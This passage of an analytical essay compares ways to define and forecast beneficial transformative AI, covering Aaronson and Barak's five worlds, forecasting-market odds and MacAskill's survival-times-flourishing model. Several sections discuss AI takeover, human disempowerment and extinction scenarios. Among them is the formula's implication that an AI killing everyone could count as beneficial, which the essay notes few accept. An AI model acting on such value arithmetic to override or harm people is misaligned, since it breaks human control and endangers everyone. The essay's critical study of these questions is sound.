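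The calculation also depends on which kind of probability is used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports, but these can date the damage too late. If the regime secretly makes itself permanent and people find out 20 years later, their evidence becomes much worse on the day they find out, although the damage happened 20 years before. Greaves therefore asks what an event would bring about, not what it would be evidence of. The same reasoning would place an AI catastrophe at the point of no return, even if people noticed it only later.

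Expected value is less useful for judging how large a transformation is. If people were already 95% sure that AI would bring a flourishing future, its arrival would raise the expected value only from 95 to 100. Greaves points out that such an event would not be a eucatastrophe, because it is close to what people expected anyway, yet it might change every part of life. A transformation that made some things much better and others much worse could also leave the expected value unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's terms are therefore best suited to judging whether a transformation is good or bad, after someone has established that it is a transformation. Greaves lists the industrial revolution, one of Karnofsky's two standards for the size of a change, among the plausible eucatastrophes of the past.

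### Five worlds, sorted by size first

In *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort possible futures in a way that more clearly separates the size of a transformation from its value. They first ask whether AI will fizzle out. If it does, it might resemble nuclear power, which is useful but fell far short of early hopes. If it does not, they ask whether civilization will recognizably continue. They ask last whether the result is good or bad.

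In "Futurama", AI remains a tool and changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mostly for the better. "AI-Dystopia" has similar technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, a tiny elite gets rich, and people can no longer resist oppression by refusing orders. In the other two worlds, AI improves itself until it is more like an alien civilization. The AIs act like benevolent gods toward people in "Singularia", but in "Paperclipalypse" they are hostile or indifferent, and humanity goes extinct.

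The name of the last world comes from a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Under this scheme, that world is as much a transformation as Singularia, because only the final question separates them. The LessWrong wiki entry *AI-Fizzle* makes this almost explicit by defining a fizzle as any future in which transformative AI is never created. The other four worlds, including the one where everyone dies, must then contain transformative AI. This definition is inclusive, but the entry also sets a lower bar than Karnofsky did, requiring only an effect as large as the computer revolution.

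Forecasts that people have since made about the five worlds show why the order of the questions is useful. The prediction site Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, has had at least two markets on these worlds, *Which AI future will we get?* and *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* Both are due to settle in 2150.

| World | Does civilization recognizably continue? | Good or bad? | First market | Second market |
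|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Neither | 6% | 10% |
| Futurama | Yes | Good | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | Yes | Bad | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | No | Good | 19% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | No | Bad | 30% | 7% |

The two markets have similar forecasts for how large the transformation will be. In both, the probability that AI transforms a civilization that recognizably continues is 45%, and the probability of a more complete break is 49% in the first and 45% in the second. But the probability of extinction "or similar" is more than four times as high in the first market as in the second. These numbers deserve little trust, since the markets are small, the prices may come from different dates, and nobody could collect on extinction. Still, a single forecast of transformative AI would have been 94% in the first market and 90% in the second, which would have hidden almost all of the difference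 between them.

The final question is also the hardest to settle. The creator of the first market called it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market", and the second depends on the opinions of Manifold's moderators in 2150. Aaronson and Barak accept that one person's Futurama could be another's AI-Dystopia. People already disagree this way about the present. Some point to the billions who have escaped poverty, and others to inequality and suffering. On Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9% and AI-Dystopia 26.3%. Some of these forecasters may expect much the same events and disagree only about how whoever settles the question will judge those events.

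Readers of the original post found futures that did not fit its categories. One wanted to add a world where civilization changes quickly, in ways so mixed that whether the result is good overall is a matter of opinion. The physicist John Preskill asked where to put a future in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it depended on whether one regarded being a cyborg as "heaven, hell, or neither". The categories also have no obvious place for a future in which an AI takes control and leaves people alive but poor, or one in which a person uses a narrow AI tool to kill everyone.

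### Multiplying survival by flourishing

Five categories cannot show *how* good a future is. Forethought's essay series Better Futures, mostly by the philosopher William MacAskill, replaces them with two numbers. *S*, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, for flourishing, is how good the future would be on average if that loss is avoided, as a fraction of the best future that is feasible. Then:

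expected value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, derives this from a rule of probability. The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving times the value if we survive, plus the chance of not surviving times the value if we do not. They set the extinction of all life from Earth at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They define "not surviving" as anything that makes a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero almost certain, so the second term is close to zero. They also assume that nothing people do now affects the risk in later centuries.

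MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates the formula with numbers close to his own views, an 80% chance of surviving and a future only 10% as good as it could be:

| Change | Calculation | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Remove all risk of not surviving | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Make every surviving future the best feasible one | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

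The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely. In general, the ratio of the second gain to the first is *S*(1 − *F*) ÷ *F*(1 − *S*), which is above 1 whenever *S* is larger than *F*. For someone who thought the chance of surviving was only 10%, but that survivors would achieve half of what was possible, the first gain would be nine times the second.

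The chance of human extinction differs from 1 − *S*. In MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a valueless superintelligence that disempowers people without killing anyone counts as a failure to survive. But a pandemic that killed every human might not count, because Forethought thinks another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization in the time remaining. Some AI takeovers might not count either. If AI killed everyone and then created a future worth 0.5% of the best one, that future would be above the 0.1% threshold, so "we" would have survived with a very low *F*. Forethought's examples of work on flourishing include getting misaligned AI to produce a somewhat better future "even if it kills us all".

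The model is most useful when safety and quality conflict. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian rule, making the whole future 5% less valuable. The expected value would fall from 0.99*F* to 0.95*F*, yet a forecaster who sorted futures only into catastrophes and everything else would count the change as an improvement. MacAskill and Assadi argue against Bostrom's principle of maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome", which they think makes sense only if nearly all futures are either excellent or close to worthless. One reader replied that Bostrom offered the principle as a rule of thumb. Another thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. That difference is a good practical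 reason to keep extinction as a separate category, even if it is not the only thing that matters.

### Objections to the two-number model

Some readers thought MacAskill was too hopeful about survival. One argued that people become more pessimistic the longer they study AI alignment, and that a risk below 10% was not defensible. Another doubted this pattern and suspected that pessimists were more likely to enter the field. The dispute has limited bearing on the model, because an 80% chance of survival already allows for a 20% risk and the argument requires only that *S* be larger than *F*. MacAskill accepted that the argument fails for anyone who thinks doom is very likely.

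A more serious problem is whether anyone can deliberately improve the distant future. MacAskill and Trammell expected that if their case failed, it would fail there. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, had raised this objection a few months earlier. He argued that the main causes of extinction are fairly well known, but nobody has a record of steering a complex civilization over thousands of years, and an action that helps in one plausible future might do harm in another. A reader replied that AI with stable, well-understood goals could make the far future predictable. Manheim answered that this was a reason to work on alignment, which most people would regard as preventing a catastrophe. The exchange shows that *S* and *F* are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because the same AI research could raise both.

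MacAskill and Trammell suspect that the two numbers are also linked because a world that narrowly avoids catastrophe is probably badly run. In their example, a well-run world has an *F* of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has an *F* of 1% and a 38% risk. Both worlds are equally likely at first, so *F* averages 10%. But if someone's action has just prevented a catastrophe, the world is 95% likely to be the badly run one, and the average falls to 1.9%. A reader objected that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also produced much of human progress, so a world that needed saving might turn out rather well. MacAskill agreed about the history but doubted that it was a guide to a world with AGI.

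The formula also assumes that *F* is positive. If the future held more suffering than happiness, for example because people created vast numbers of miserable digital minds, a higher chance of survival would make things worse. Under the formula, an AI that prevented such a future by killing everyone would then be beneficial. Few people would accept this conclusion, which is one reason to be careful about using a single score to decide which transformations are beneficial.

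### Three cases that divide theories of value

All of these proposals leave the choice of values to the user. Under most theories of value, AI that makes everyone healthy and free is good, and AI that kills everyone and then stops working is bad. The theories differ on cases where people lose control but live well, where people choose to be replaced, and where AI kills everyone and then flourishes.

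The table compares three views. The first is based on total welfare, regardless of who has it. The second requires a good future to be recognizably human. The third is based on what happens to people alive at the time and whether they agreed to it.

| What happens | Welfare of any being | A human future | The people alive at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control without consent, and people live well | Good | Bad | Mixed |
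| People freely choose happy successors and die out | Good | Bad | Good |
| AI kills everyone, and its successors flourish | Good, if their welfare is great enough | Bad | Bad |

**Humanity survives but loses control.** Aaronson and Barak call Singularia a utopia, although the AIs are firmly in charge. One reader of MacAskill's post likewise thought that happy digital beings could create a flourishing future even if they outnumbered and disempowered humans. Both judgments put welfare first. But Moorhouse (2026) describes a "humanity forever" view in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. On this view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what people care about today, even if those successors reflected carefully on morality and did nothing offensive. One of AI Impacts' survey questions fits this view more closely, since it groups permanent and severe disempowerment with extinction.

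**People choose to be succeeded.** In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects that an AI takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. He estimates a roughly 25% chance of literal extinction within 300 years of a takeover. That estimate excludes cases in which people make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have continued, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

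This exclusion makes sense for someone who wants to know how dangerous takeover is to people, but consent does not settle the matter for everyone. If people chose to die out and left nothing behind, the loss would still be enormous on a view that adds up welfare, because so many happy lives would never happen, though there might be nothing wrong on a view concerned only with people who exist. The exclusion would also be hard to apply in a forecasting question. An AI system good enough at persuasion could obtain everyone's agreement, and judges would have to decide whether people had been informed or merely convinced. They might also have to decide how many people can choose on behalf of the rest.

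Greaves thinks human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if AI successors flourish afterwards, as long as they are intelligent and sentient. Even successors without feelings might be acceptable if they created many other beings with good lives. Isaac Grosof, who commented on the five worlds, would draw the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse in the same place, by asking whether *anyone* has an interesting and joyful life. Moorhouse contrasts the "humanity forever" view with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", according to which a great future would have to be radically different from humanity today.

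Yudkowsky partly shares this outlook, even though he is among the most pessimistic writers about AI. In a comment on the same post, he wrote that he would like to fill the galaxies with intelligent life that knows happiness and empathy, and he did not require it to be human. But he expects unaligned AI to produce no such life. His disagreement with someone who welcomes AI successors is therefore mostly about predictions rather than values.

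The philosopher Peter Singer holds an extreme version of the impartial view. A reader of MacAskill's post quoted an exchange in which the economist Tyler Cowen described aliens who might wipe out humanity and be happier on Earth than people could be. Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one." Another reader called this chilling and compared it to genocide. One can partly accept both positions by judging an outcome separately from how it came about. Killing eight billion people could be a monstrous wrong even if what followed was wonderful. MacAskill notes that his essays are about which outcomes are best, not whether any means of reaching them would be permissible.

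People could also disagree about whether human extinction would be bad if nothing followed it. Greaves notes that some writers think early extinction would be good because of the harm people do to other animals, and that theories which give strong priority to preventing suffering are less likely to imply that it would be bad. These are minority views, but they mean that going from "AI kills everyone" to "AI makes things worse" still requires a value judgment.

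### Two worries about the name

People who disagree about such cases will give different answers to any forecasting question that asks about a *beneficial* transformation. Suppose two forecasters both see a 30% chance that AI makes people prosperous and a 10% chance that it kills everyone and its successors flourish. If only one of them thinks the second outcome would be good, that forecaster will give a 40% chance of beneficial transformative AI, while the other will give 30%. They agree on how likely each outcome is, but someone who saw only the two forecasts might look for a technical disagreement that does not exist.

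The judgment might also go unnoticed. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the most popular definitions of existential risk, including those based on expected value, are techno-utopian. Under such a definition, failing to achieve a particular kind of grand future is a catastrophe, and people who never wanted that future have no reason to accept this. MacAskill would leave open which future to aim for, because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. If he is right, a forecaster can hardly predict whether people in 2100 will judge a transformation to have been good.

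The opposite worry is that a neutral term makes disaster sound like progress, because people usually hear "transformative" as praise. In the earlier example of 100 futures, the inclusive definition gives a 40% chance of transformative AI. Someone who saw only that figure could easily mistake it for good news, although everyone dies in a quarter of the futures it covers.

Some evidence suggests that specialists and the public had been hearing very different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. This supports the worry only indirectly, because the odds shocked people, not the word "transformative". But researchers had been publishing such odds for years before a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher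 brought them to wide attention.

Scores can also make a future seem worse than it would be. Moorhouse worries that rating a future at a tiny fraction of the best feasible one makes it sound barren. A world like ours but without any harm or pain might get such a score, yet people there would still have real joy and freedom.

Greaves considers whether existential catastrophe should have a purely descriptive definition, partly because some scientific settings discourage evaluative terms. She is not convinced. She suggests keeping the concept evaluative, using it to pick out the events most worth studying, and then analyzing those events in more neutral terms. For AI, this could mean asking about the death of all humans, or a permanent loss of human control, and leaving readers to decide how bad each would be. The choice of events would still reflect the values of whoever chose them, but readers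 who disagreed with those values could still use the answers.
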